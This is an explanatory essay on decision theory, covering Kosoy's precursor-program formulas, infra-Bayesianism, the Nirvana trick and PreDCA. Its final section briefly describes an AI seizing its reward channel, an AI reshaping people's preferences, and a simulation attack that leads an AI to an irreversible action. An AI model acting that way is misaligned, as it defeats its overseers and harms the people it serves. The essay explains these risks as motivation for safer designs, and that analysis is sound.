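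### Formulas that refer to the agent's origin

To make the idea precise, Kosoy introduces a precursor program *P*, which outputs G's program. *P*() stands for that output. Her simplest change to the updateless formula replaces *A* with *P*(), so that G maximises

E(*U* | *P*()(*j*) = π(*j*) for every input *j*).

G no longer needs its own source code, so it doesn't need quining. But suppose Omega simulates an agent that uses this new formula. The simulation doesn't run *P*, so G should take both boxes. G has limited time, though, and may have to guess what *P* outputs. If it suspects that *P* outputs an agent using this formula, then supposing that *P*'s output takes one box is evidence that the formula recommends one box, and so that the simulation took one box too. With some settings this makes G take one box, and its creator loses $1,000.

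Kosoy's remedy is for G to imagine that *P* outputs a lookup table, a program that lists an answer for every input and does no reasoning. G maximises

E(*U* | *P*() = Table(π)).

A table with the entry "take one box" is no evidence about what any formula recommends, so the unwanted link disappears. In the anti-Newcomb problem, G now takes both boxes, because the simulation would have done the same thing whatever table *P* produced. In the original Newcomb's problem, G takes one box, because Omega examines whatever *P* produced.

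The trouble is the size of the table. An input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, and the table needs a row for each. The ordinary updateless formula has the same problem, since it also searches through complete policies. Kosoy therefore lets G search through programs, which can be much shorter than tables, and maximise

E(*U* | *P*() = *Q*),

where *Q* is any program that takes G's inputs and gives outputs. But the best *Q* might be the program that this formula describes. To run it, G would have to repeat the search, find the same program and start again.

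A time limit prevents the loop. G spends part of its time searching for *Q* and the rest running it on the input. During the search it maximises

E(*U* | *P*() = Wait(*Q*)),

where Wait(*Q*) is a program that does nothing for as long as the search takes and then runs *Q* in the time that remains. This works in principle, but G ignores its actual input until the search is over. An agent with something urgent in front of it would first have to plan for everything else that it might have seen.

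Kosoy's last two versions look only at the input *i* that G has received. In one of them, G chooses the output *o* that maximises

E(*U* | *P*() begins with "if the input is *i*, output *o* and stop").

The rest of the program is left open, so G can fail to coordinate its responses to different inputs, as in Dai's first version of updateless theory. An example from Demski and colleagues shows how this can leave an agent with less money. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again after hearing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance that it pressed green the first time, then at the second choice green has an expected value of 10*p* dollars and red 5(1 − *p*). The agent therefore presses red whenever *p* is below one third, although always pressing green pays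 twice as much as always pressing red.

The final version fills in the rest of the program with G's own code, and so brings quining back:

E(*U* | *P*() = "if the input is *i*, output *o* and stop; otherwise run *A*").

Now G knows that the same reasoning produces its responses to other inputs. Kosoy hopes this is enough to coordinate those responses. People often claim that updateless agents in different universes can reach mutually beneficial outcomes by reasoning about each other, and this should be even easier for agents with the same utility function. Kosoy admits that, by the same argument, ordinary updateless agents wouldn't need to choose whole policies. Demski and colleagues have to assume coordination to prove that an agent choosing one response at a time won't want to modify itself. They assume that it never gets stuck with responses that are each best given the others but poor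 as a whole.

Agents that can't read their own code, such as humans, must use one of the versions without quining. But those versions require a description of *P*, which humans can't access either. Kosoy recognises a similar difficulty for AI, since human programmers can't realistically write formal models of themselves into the machine. She planned to replace the programmer with an average over all theories of physics that contain the AI's hardware, giving more weight to simpler theories.

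### Problems designed to defeat one algorithm

One commenter thought that Kosoy's complaint about updateless theory could be made about any theory, because for every algorithm one can imagine a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run it. Kosoy replied that the beam responds to the algorithm and not to its decisions. She accepted that no theory is best for every problem, but hoped that one might be best for every decision-determined problem, which Yudkowsky defined as one in which only the agent's decisions matter.

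She then gave a harder problem of that kind, in which Omega simulates XDT and penalises the player for making the same choice. If XDT chooses at random, with equal probabilities, every player is equally likely to match it and none can do better. Another commenter objected that Omega could predict the probabilities and penalise those. Kosoy agreed that Omega could run many copies of the player and of XDT, and penalise the player if the two sets of results are too similar. She proposed that the creator give the player a random password that its copies share but Omega can't read. The commenter said this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy answered that it still leaves a wide class of problems, including Newcomb's.

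A second problem from drnickbone's post is harder to escape. The player may take one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. Omega simulates a timeless agent many times and puts the money in the box that this agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. The timeless agent's best option is to pick at random, which wins 10% of the time. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and win every time.

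Suppose Omega simulates XDT instead. Whatever probabilities XDT assigns to the ten boxes, the least likely one has at most a 10% probability. A creator could therefore build a program that always takes that box and wins. So no algorithm meets Kosoy's standard of correctness here, even though the payoff depends only on which box the player takes. Her standard needs a narrower class of problems than the decision-determined ones.

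### An agent that can work out what its creator did

Wei Dai raised a different worry in the comments. If G has more computing power than *P*, it can run *P* and see which program *P* outputs. G then knows that all but one of the suppositions it has to compare are false. Schwarz finds the same difficulty in functional theory, where it concerns G's decision rather than its creator's.

Kosoy suggested that G should calculate its expectations using only as much computing power as *P* had. *P* couldn't have simulated itself, so its output is still uncertain with that much power. G could use its extra power to search through more candidate programs. Kosoy added that she needed to think more about this.

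Under the proposal, G would set aside mathematical knowledge in the way that an updateless agent sets aside observations. An agent that uses *P*'s actual output has in effect updated on what its creator did. A similar problem, "agent simulates predictor", appears on a list of open problems in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*. In that problem, the agent has far more computing power than Omega, so it could work out Omega's prediction before choosing. It would then be in much the same position as someone looking into a transparent box.

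### Copies with unrelated origins

Quining also has a benefit that Kosoy's method might lack. In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are programs that can read each other's source code, and a program that recognises a copy of itself can safely cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of provability to build programs that cooperate even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. A commenter objected that agents that identify themselves by origin would fail to cooperate in such games.

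Kosoy replied that two XDT agents will cooperate if their precursor programs are symmetric, because an assumption about one program's output also determines the other's. An agent using the version with a time limit can also cooperate with an ordinary updateless agent, since one of the programs it can imagine being is an updateless agent. Agents using the other versions don't seem able to do this. But she thinks G should not cooperate with an opponent that is a copy purely by coincidence, because G's creator would have gained nothing by building a cooperator.

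*Lucky Omega Problem* describes a coincidence of this kind. A Programmer sends a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against *X*, a program that Omega draws at random from an enormous but finite set. Omega truthfully tells the Programmer's program whether *X* has the same source code, but always tells *X* "yes". The Programmer has sent a general-purpose agent that tries to maximise her utility, and this agent hears "yes".

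A causal agent that hears "yes" and is unsure which player it is will cooperate. It is probably *X*, since *X* always hears "yes" and the Programmer's player almost never does. A functional agent also cooperates, because its function certainly controls *X* and only possibly controls the Programmer's player. But the best program for the Programmer to send is one that always defects, so by Kosoy's standard the agent should defect. A commenter thought nothing could settle whether the agent should maximise from the Programmer's position before the draw or from its own position after hearing "yes", but preferred the second.

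The distinction would matter if an AI built by humans met one built by aliens. Dai imagined that each must decide whether to build up arms, with payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He said that if both use Kosoy's theory, the human-built AI's choice depends on how strongly its designer's decisions correlate with the alien designer's. Two AIs that reason identically might still fight if their designers had little in common.

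Dai's later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still lists a related puzzle as unsolved. When a few causal agents play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in a population of mostly updateless agents who can't recognise them, the causal agents do better, so they have no reason to become updateless. Kosoy replied that sufficiently different agents may well defect against each other, because the original argument for cooperating was that the other player is similar.

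### Who programmed G?

Kosoy doesn't apply her method to Prometheus, so what follows extends her work. The part of *P* can go to whoever gave Prometheus his blueprints in *You're in Newcomb's Box*. Suppose this designer shares G's utility function and knows how Prometheus will judge her blueprints. With the usual numbers, a one-boxer is worth 990 to her and a two-boxer 120, so she would design a one-boxer, even though it gives up $100. G should therefore take only box B.

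Suppose instead that Prometheus is *P*. The formulas then condition on *P* having output some program, so Prometheus has already created G. If *U* measures G's utility, G therefore takes both boxes, as causal and evidential agents do after updating on their existence. A Prometheus who shared G's utility function would prefer to create two-boxers.

Prometheus in the story evidently wants something else. Suppose a one-boxer is worth 10 to him and a two-boxer −10. If *U* measures his utility, G should take only box B.

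| Who counts as *P* | Whose utility *U* measures | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer of the blueprints | G's (and the designer's) | 990 | 120 |
| Prometheus | G's | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Prometheus | Prometheus's | 10 | −10 |

Kosoy's formulas contain only one utility, which makes sense when a programmer builds an AI to pursue her own goals. But they give G no reason to adopt the goals of a creator whose goals differ from its own. If *U* always measured the creator's utility, G should cooperate with a god who enjoyed seeing people cut off their own legs, however little G valued the life it got in return.

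The answer in Procreation also depends on what counts as G's origin. If *P* is the father, then in the lookup-table version the son supposes that his father produced a son who stays childless. This doesn't change how the father decided, just as a different player doesn't change Omega's simulation in the anti-Newcomb problem. The son therefore stays childless, as a causal agent would. But if *P* is an earlier designer who gave father and son the same decision procedure, a different procedure would also change the father's choice. The son then has children, as functional decision theory recommends. The formulas take *P* as given, so they don't determine which of the two is the son's origin.

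## Policy-dependent hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's 2015 formulas give G a single probability distribution over everything it is unsure about. Her later work with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, drops that assumption. The podcast AXRP (2021) described their theory, infra-Bayesianism, as a way to handle worlds that an agent cannot fully describe, including worlds that simulate the agent and treat it better or worse depending on what it will do. A creator who predicts G's policy is part of such a world, but whether the theory can represent policy-contingent creation depends on what kind of mistakes the creator makes.

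### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world, assigns each one a probability, and updates the probabilities on evidence. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of the descriptions is true. Diffractor and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, point out that this assumption fails when the agent is part of the world it describes, because a complete description would have to include the agent itself and perhaps other agents more complex than itself. But the agent can still learn a property of the world, such as "every other bit in this sequence is 0", without describing the rest.

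An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that have some such property. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that a person knows that half the balls in one urn are white and knows nothing about a second urn. As *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) recounts, John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but that the argument for this figure has more weight for the first urn. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the second urn would instead allow any probability of white from 0 to 1.

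Without probabilities to average over, the agent looks at the worst case. Let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over outcomes that hypothesis Θ allows when the agent's policy is π, and let *U* be the agent's utility. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min E_μ(*U*), taken over all distributions μ in Θ(π).

This is the maximin rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, illustrate it with a gambling machine that has two arms. Each arm pays 1 or nothing, and the agent knows only a range for each arm's chance of paying:

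- Arm 1 pays with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, so its worst case is 0.3.
- Arm 2 pays with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8, so its worst case is 0.4.

The agent keeps pulling arm 2 even after arm 1 has paid out many times, because in this example the payout probabilities can change before every pull, and an adversary may be setting them.

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, each with an ordinary prior probability. It finds the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages those values using the prior. This limits the rule's pessimism, because a hypothesis that allows a catastrophe counts only in proportion to its probability.

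### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

Since Θ(π) can differ from one policy to another, a hypothesis can make outcomes depend directly on the policy. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Θ(one-box) contains only the outcome "$1,000,000" and Θ(two-box) contains only "$1,000", so the agent takes one box. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), a later post in Diffractor and Kosoy's sequence, calls a Θ of this kind a belief function.

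The same answer is harder to get from ordinary environments, which respond to what an agent does and not to what it would do. Newcomb's problem splits into two such environments, one where the predictor has forecast one-boxing and box B is full, and one where it has forecast two-boxing and box B is empty. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, one-boxing guarantees nothing and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so it takes both boxes.

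The Nirvana trick changes this answer by writing a forecast of the agent's policy into each environment. If the agent ever acts against the forecast, its history ends in a state called Nirvana, which has infinite reward.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Worst case without Nirvana | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | Nirvana (otherwise $0) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
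| Take both boxes | Nirvana (otherwise $1,001,000) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the minimum, so for each policy the worst case is the environment with the correct forecast. The agent now takes one box, even though neither environment depends on its policy.

The agent never pursues Nirvana, because the definition of a hypothesis requires every policy to have at least one possible environment without it. The trick also requires deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its boxes would contradict any fixed forecast half the time, and every environment would then look infinitely good. Diffractor and Kosoy describe a milder version in which Nirvana pays the highest ordinary reward, 1, at every later step. This version fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems, because a finite reward may not outweigh a misprediction that is unlikely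 to be revealed.

Critics find the trick artificial because the modeller gives certain branches infinite reward only to exclude them from the minimum, and could simply have crossed them out. The criticism is fair when someone already knows the problem and is writing it down by hand. According to a later comment under Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction, the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but follows naturally from a cleaner version of the mathematics.

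### What remains after an update

Causal and evidential agents discard the branch without G as soon as G learns that it exists. An infra-Bayesian agent also updates, but it keeps a record of what the discarded branches were worth. Diffractor and Kosoy show why it needs one. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
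- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Judged before the toss, the best policy is to say "tails" every time. It is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores the tails branch, each answer pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent. But its policy of saying "tails" after tails already secures 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts included, saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as it originally planned.

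Sets of probability distributions are therefore not enough, and the full theory replaces each distribution with a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its remaining weight, and *b* is the value of the branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an agent updating in this way never disagrees with its earlier self about which continuation is better.

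The pair suits G's situation well. When G hears Omega's speech, it learns that Prometheus created it. Prometheus is 90% accurate, so the pair for taking only box B has λ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1u₀, and the pair for taking both has λ = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9u₀. If u₀ is zero, G still compares 990 with 120, even though it knows it exists. The post explains *b* as the utility the agent gets if the environment doesn't exist.

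### A creator who never errs

So far, G's hypothesis has depended directly on its policy. The Nirvana trick is meant to produce the same result from environments that don't depend on the policy. To test it, suppose first that H predicts perfectly, creates G if G's policy is to take only box B, and otherwise creates nobody. As before, G gets 1,100 if it exists and takes one box, and non-existence is worth 0. There are two environments, one for each forecast H can make.

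| | H forecast "only B" and created G | H forecast "both" and did not create G | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |

The trick fails because, in the right-hand environment, H has wrongly decided that a one-boxing G would take both boxes. G could prove H wrong only by acting, but it never gets to act because H doesn't create it. One-boxing and two-boxing therefore have the same worst-case payoff, 0, and the maximin rule gives G no reason to prefer one-boxing.

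Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails in the same way. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* considers an agent that would take only box B if B were full and both boxes if B were empty. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the agent always takes both, the agent finds box B empty, takes both boxes and never contradicts the forecast.

The post gives a formal condition, pseudocausality, for when Nirvana can be added without changing the problem. Suppose a hypothesis allows some distribution over histories under policy π, and every history with positive probability is also consistent with another policy, π′. Pseudocausality requires the hypothesis to allow the same distribution under π′, because the two policies behave identically in every history that might occur, so no ordinary environment could treat them differently.

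Perfect policy-contingent creation violates pseudocausality. If G's policy is to take both boxes, the only possible history is "H never creates G". G does nothing in that history, so the history is also consistent with the policy of taking only box B. Pseudocausality would therefore require that H might also refuse to create a one-boxer, but a perfect H always creates one-boxers. The post calls hypotheses that violate this condition "acausal".

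According to the post, perfect predictors cause this trouble when an agent accepts a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, as Prometheus asks G to do, but not when an agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. Suppose non-existence is worth 1,000 to G, the life H would create it for is worth only 400, and G could lower this to 300 by sabotaging H's plans. H creates G only if it predicts no sabotage. If H wrongly predicts that a saboteur will cooperate, it creates G, and G then contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. Sabotage therefore guarantees G 1,000, while cooperation guarantees only 400. If H is a perfect predictor, it doesn't create a G that would sabotage its plans, which is the outcome G prefers.

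Strictly speaking, the direct description of the sabotage case also violates the 2020 condition, since "H never creates G" is consistent with cooperating. The violation is harmless because it only adds a better outcome to the cooperator's set, which leaves the worst case unchanged. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), by Brittany Gelb, uses a definition that allows such harmless violations. It calls a problem pseudocausal if there is an optimal policy π\* such that every policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π\* is also optimal. The sabotage case satisfies this definition. The Prometheus case doesn't, because taking both boxes leads only to a history that is consistent with one-boxing, but is worth 0 instead of the optimal 1,100. It would satisfy the definition if G valued non-existence at 1,100 or more, since taking both boxes would then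 be optimal.

### A small chance of being created anyway

Now suppose H creates G 1% of the time even when it forecasts that G will take both boxes. A one-boxer that H misjudges then has a 1% chance of existing and proving H wrong.

| | H forecast "only B" and created G | H forecast "both" and created G 1% of the time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 1,100 | 1% chance of Nirvana, so infinite | 1,100 |
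| Take both boxes | Nirvana | 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 | 12 |

One-boxing now guarantees 1,100. Any chance above zero would be enough, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite reward is infinitely valuable. The hypothesis is also pseudocausal. A two-boxer's possible histories now include "H creates G and G takes both boxes", which is inconsistent with one-boxing, so the two policies need not share a distribution. The hypothesis is pseudocausal for the original Prometheus too, who mistakenly creates a tenth of the two-boxers. The trick then guarantees 990 for one-boxing and 120 for two-boxing, the same as the updateless values.

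But it isn't enough for H to be fallible. Suppose that Prometheus judges every blueprint correctly but is too busy to act on 10% of them, so he creates nobody from those. He still never creates anyone he expects to take both boxes, so a one-boxer he misjudged would have no chance to act, and both policies again guarantee 0. The trick works again if the inspector who can cancel launches is too busy to check 10% of the programs. A program she would have wrongly cancelled then has a 10% chance to run and prove her wrong, so one-boxing guarantees 1,100 and two-boxing only 120.

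For H's mistakes to make a problem pseudocausal, G must also end up in the situation that the forecast was about. The earlier rival to Prometheus creates people who would take both boxes if they heard Omega's speech, but never lets them hear it. However many one-boxers he creates by mistake, none are ever offered the boxes. Every history is then consistent with both policies, so no error rate makes this problem pseudocausal.

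### Representing a perfect creator

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers three ways to deal with a predictor that never errs. The simplest is to do without ordinary environments and use the acausal hypothesis directly. Θ(only B) then contains just the history in which H creates G, and Θ(both) just the history in which it doesn't. The guarantees are 1,100 for only B and 0 for both, so G takes one box. Infra-Bayesianism can therefore handle a perfect creator even though the Nirvana trick fails in that case.

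Another way is to assign misjudged one-boxers an infinitesimal chance of being created, smaller than any positive number but not zero. In the post's terms, this turns a measure into a *surmeasure*. The rules treat any route to Nirvana, however unlikely, as infinitely good, so taking the minimum avoids such routes. The post proves that every acausal hypothesis can be translated into a hypothesis of this kind and back without loss.

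The remaining way is to have the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends. For G, this requires a coin that H can see before deciding whether to create G. If the coin comes up "explore", H knows that G will do the opposite of what it intends. So if G intends to one-box but H forecasts that it intends to two-box, H expects G to take only box B and creates it. G's intention then contradicts H's forecast, and G reaches Nirvana. This works, but it changes the original problem by giving G a real chance of existing despite H's forecast of its intention.

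One can also argue that the failure should not be fixed, because a learning agent must be able to drop a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out. Suppose G is inclined to take both boxes and hears Omega's speech. If H were perfect, this could not have happened, so G has good evidence that H isn't perfect. Requiring G to act as if H were perfect would force it to keep a hypothesis it has just refuted.

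Even a direct description must satisfy a continuity condition, which requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. Some creators violate this condition. Suppose H creates G only if G will pay $100 *some* day, and G cares less about costs the later they come. Paying later is then always better, but if G never pays, H doesn't create it, so no policy is best. According to the post, the continuity condition ensures that a best policy exists.

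### Recent reformulations

Gelb's post replaces Nirvana with missing probability. When the agent acts against the forecast, the branch stops and its probability is dropped from the calculation. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. She measures losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the agent minimises its worst-case expected loss. A dropped branch adds no loss, so it counts the same as the best outcome. This is close to the finite version of Nirvana, and it answers the complaint that the modeller should just cross out the contradictory branches.

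Gelb works through several problems in this form:

| Problem | What the infra-Bayesian agent does | Is this the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses to pay | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | Expects an empty box and takes both | No |
| Transparent Newcomb, small chance of a full box anyway | Takes only box B when it is full | Yes, over many repetitions |

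In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't. Evidential theory recommends paying, since paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Causal theory recommends refusing. The infra-Bayesian agent's expected loss is $10,990 if it pays and $10,000 if it refuses, because paying doesn't change the chance of termites.

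The last row of the table shows a drawback of making Nirvana finite. In a single round, Gelb's agent is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing when it sees a full box, whatever the predictor's error rate. The original Prometheus example has the same problem. Contradicting H's forecast is now worth no more than the best ordinary outcome, 1,200. If H misjudges a one-boxer, the one-boxer has a 10% chance of being created and contradicting the forecast, so this environment is worth 0.1 × 1,200 = 120. Taking both boxes also guarantees 120, so G is indifferent.

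Repetition breaks the tie. Suppose H decides twice whether to create G, and misjudges a one-boxer both times. The chance that G gets no opportunity to contradict H is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the one-boxer's guarantee rises to 0.19 × 1,200 = 228 per round, while a two-boxer's stays at 120. As the number of rounds grows, the one-boxer's guarantee approaches 990, the amount an updateless agent expects.

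Gelb proves a general version of this result. If a problem is pseudocausal and the agent faces it repeatedly, giving almost as much weight to later rounds as to earlier ones, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem. Policies that come close to the lowest guaranteed loss also come close to the lowest loss in the original problem. In the proof, every misprediction that hurts the agent also removes at least a fixed share of the probability. After many such mispredictions, almost no probability is left to contribute to the loss, so the worst case can include only a limited number of them.

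The theorem is harder to apply to creation than to boxes, because an agent can remember finding an empty box in an earlier round, but an agent that H never creates remembers nothing. The repeated problem makes more sense for a program whose operators decide each morning whether to start it, and which can read a log of the days they left it off. If H creates G at most once, the finite version leaves a tie.

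Aryal and colleagues have since built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α dollars on average and always taking two earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of that threshold. But its programmers had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that the agent calculates correctly once it has the right hypothesis. A G that had to discover H's existence would face a much harder task.

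### Comparison with the updateless choice

If an agent knows exactly how the world depends on its policy, infra-Bayesianism recommends the same policy as updateless decision theory. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves this for direct hypotheses, whether or not the predictor makes mistakes. If the agent considers a set of such worlds possible but has no probabilities for them, it chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set. The post calls this "maximin UDT".

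The two approaches can disagree when G doesn't know what kind of creator it has. Suppose that either Prometheus or his rival has G's blueprint, and that G represents both creators directly:

| G's policy | If Prometheus has the blueprint | If the rival has it | Average with equal probabilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 990 | 100 | 545 | 100 |
| Take both boxes | 120 | 900 | 510 | 120 |

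An updateless G that considers the two creators equally likely takes one box. A G with Knightian uncertainty about which creator it has takes both boxes because this raises its worst-case payoff from 100 to 120, even though it gives up a possible 870 under Prometheus.

If G treats the two creators as separate hypotheses and gives each a probability of one half, it averages 990 and 100 as the updateless agent does, and the disagreement disappears. So G's choice depends on which of its uncertainties it has probabilities for, and the maximin rule doesn't determine that. Schwarz doubted that anyone could say which demon an agent is more likely to meet. If he is right, Knightian uncertainty describes G's position more accurately than a probability of one half, but G's choice then depends entirely on the least favourable creator in the set.

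Aryal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. In their experiment, one arm of a gambling machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is risky. They measured each agent's regret, which is how much less it could expect to earn than an agent that knew the true world. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds only a 1% chance had a median regret of 609.6, while one with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Maximin therefore protects an agent whose probabilities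 would have been badly wrong, but can increase its regret when they would have been right. G may have very little evidence about its possible creators, which makes this protection more valuable but also makes it harder to decide which creators belong in the set.

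## How an AI could identify the agents that created it

In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), in which an AI looks for evidence of who created it in order to learn what it should want. The AI works out which agents could have prevented it from existing, picks out the humans among them (or the one human who is using it), and acts on their utility functions.

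Designers usually plan to tell an AI what they want through a channel such as a reward signal. An AI that gains control of the channel can collect rewards without doing what anyone wanted, and an AI that can influence people might give them preferences that are easier to satisfy. In PreDCA, the AI instead infers people's preferences from what they did before it existed, which its later actions cannot change.

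Kosoy had another reason for wanting an AI to know its origins. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligent AI called Kappa and another agent, Mu, which exists in a purely hypothetical universe. To influence our universe, Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings, designed to make "I am in Mu's simulation" a simpler hypothesis than the truth. If Kappa favours simple hypotheses, it becomes confident that it is in the simulation. At a moment it chooses, Mu makes the simulation depart from reality in a way that leads Kappa to take an irreversible action in Mu's favour.

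Mu doesn't have to exist for this to work, as long as Kappa can predict in some detail what an agent like Mu would want. The advantage in simplicity can also be small. In a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, so a simulation hypothesis 20 bits shorter than the true hypothesis starts out about a million times as probable. If Kappa could tell that Mu is its creator under the simulation hypothesis, it could discard that hypothesis before acting on it.

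### A world model that includes the AI

Standard models of AI divide the world into an agent and an environment, which exchange actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel call agents of this kind Cartesian. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses only describe what it will observe after each action, so they can't explain where the agent came from, and its existence is taken as an axiom. Humans, by contrast, favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains their existence, and they also use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

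Cartesian hypotheses are also complicated. The laws of physics describe particles or fields, so the agent needs extra "bridge rules" to translate a description of these into, say, the brightness of each pixel in its camera. Mu can exploit this by designing a simulation that needs simpler bridge rules.

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to do without bridge rules. It rests on computationalism, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) defines as the view that something exists if the universe instantiates a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. On this view, G exists if and only if the universe runs G's program.

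A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the physical state of the universe. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program, and in most of them some outputs are wrong. In one, for example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 16. The AI can have Knightian uncertainty about which computational universe is true. The hypothesis links each computational universe to the physical states compatible with it.

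The bridge transform uses these links to derive which programs the universe is running. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

In a toy example, the universe contains one lamp, and there are two programs, P and Q, that each output 0 or 1. The AI has Knightian uncertainty about both outputs and hypothesizes that the lamp is on exactly when P outputs 1.

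| Output of P | Output of Q | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off |
| 0 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 0 | On |
| 1 | 1 | On |

The lamp is off if we suppose that P outputs 0 and on if we suppose that P outputs 1. These suppositions lead to different physical worlds, so this universe is running P. Supposing an output for Q doesn't determine whether the lamp is on, so nothing here indicates that the universe is running Q.

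The bridge transform represents this as a set of computational universes consistent with the physical state. When the lamp is on, only the bottom two rows of the table remain. P's output is the same in both rows but Q's differs, so the physical state determines only P's output.

In an intermediate case, the lamp might match P only 90% of the time. It is then on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and 0.1 if P outputs 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the universe runs P with probability at least 0.8. This makes sense because a lamp that copied P 80% of the time and otherwise followed a fair coin would behave in exactly this way.

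The method needs Knightian uncertainty. If the hypothesis were a single probability distribution, it would already assign a definite probability to Q's output, and the assumption that Q has a particular output would contradict that probability. The transform would then count nearly every program as running.

An AI can use the same test to find itself. Filan and Kosoy discuss an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its program outputs "raise the left hand" when given a red room as input, then supposes that it outputs "raise the right hand" instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. If the universe doesn't run the program on any input, the agent doesn't exist under that hypothesis.

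### Programs that might always be running

The original bridge transform can establish that P is running, but never that Q is not running. According to Kosoy, this is because any description of the universe might be a coarse summary of a more detailed one. The atoms in the lamp might be running Q in a way that the description "on" leaves out. The AI therefore always has Knightian uncertainty about whether Q is running.

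This limits what the AI can want. A maximin agent that disliked Q would assume the worst case, in which Q is running, whatever the agent did, so its preferences about Q could never affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the AI never prefer fewer programs to be running, a rule they call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the most controversial part of the framework and that she didn't have a good understanding of what to make of it.

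The principle is a serious problem for PreDCA because people want some things to stop. If a program amounts to a person in pain, an AI bound by the principle can't prefer that the universe not run it, even when everyone the AI serves would prefer this. The principle also complicates the search for creators, because the AI must recognise situations in which its own program does not run, and the original transform can show at most that the program isn't guaranteed to run.

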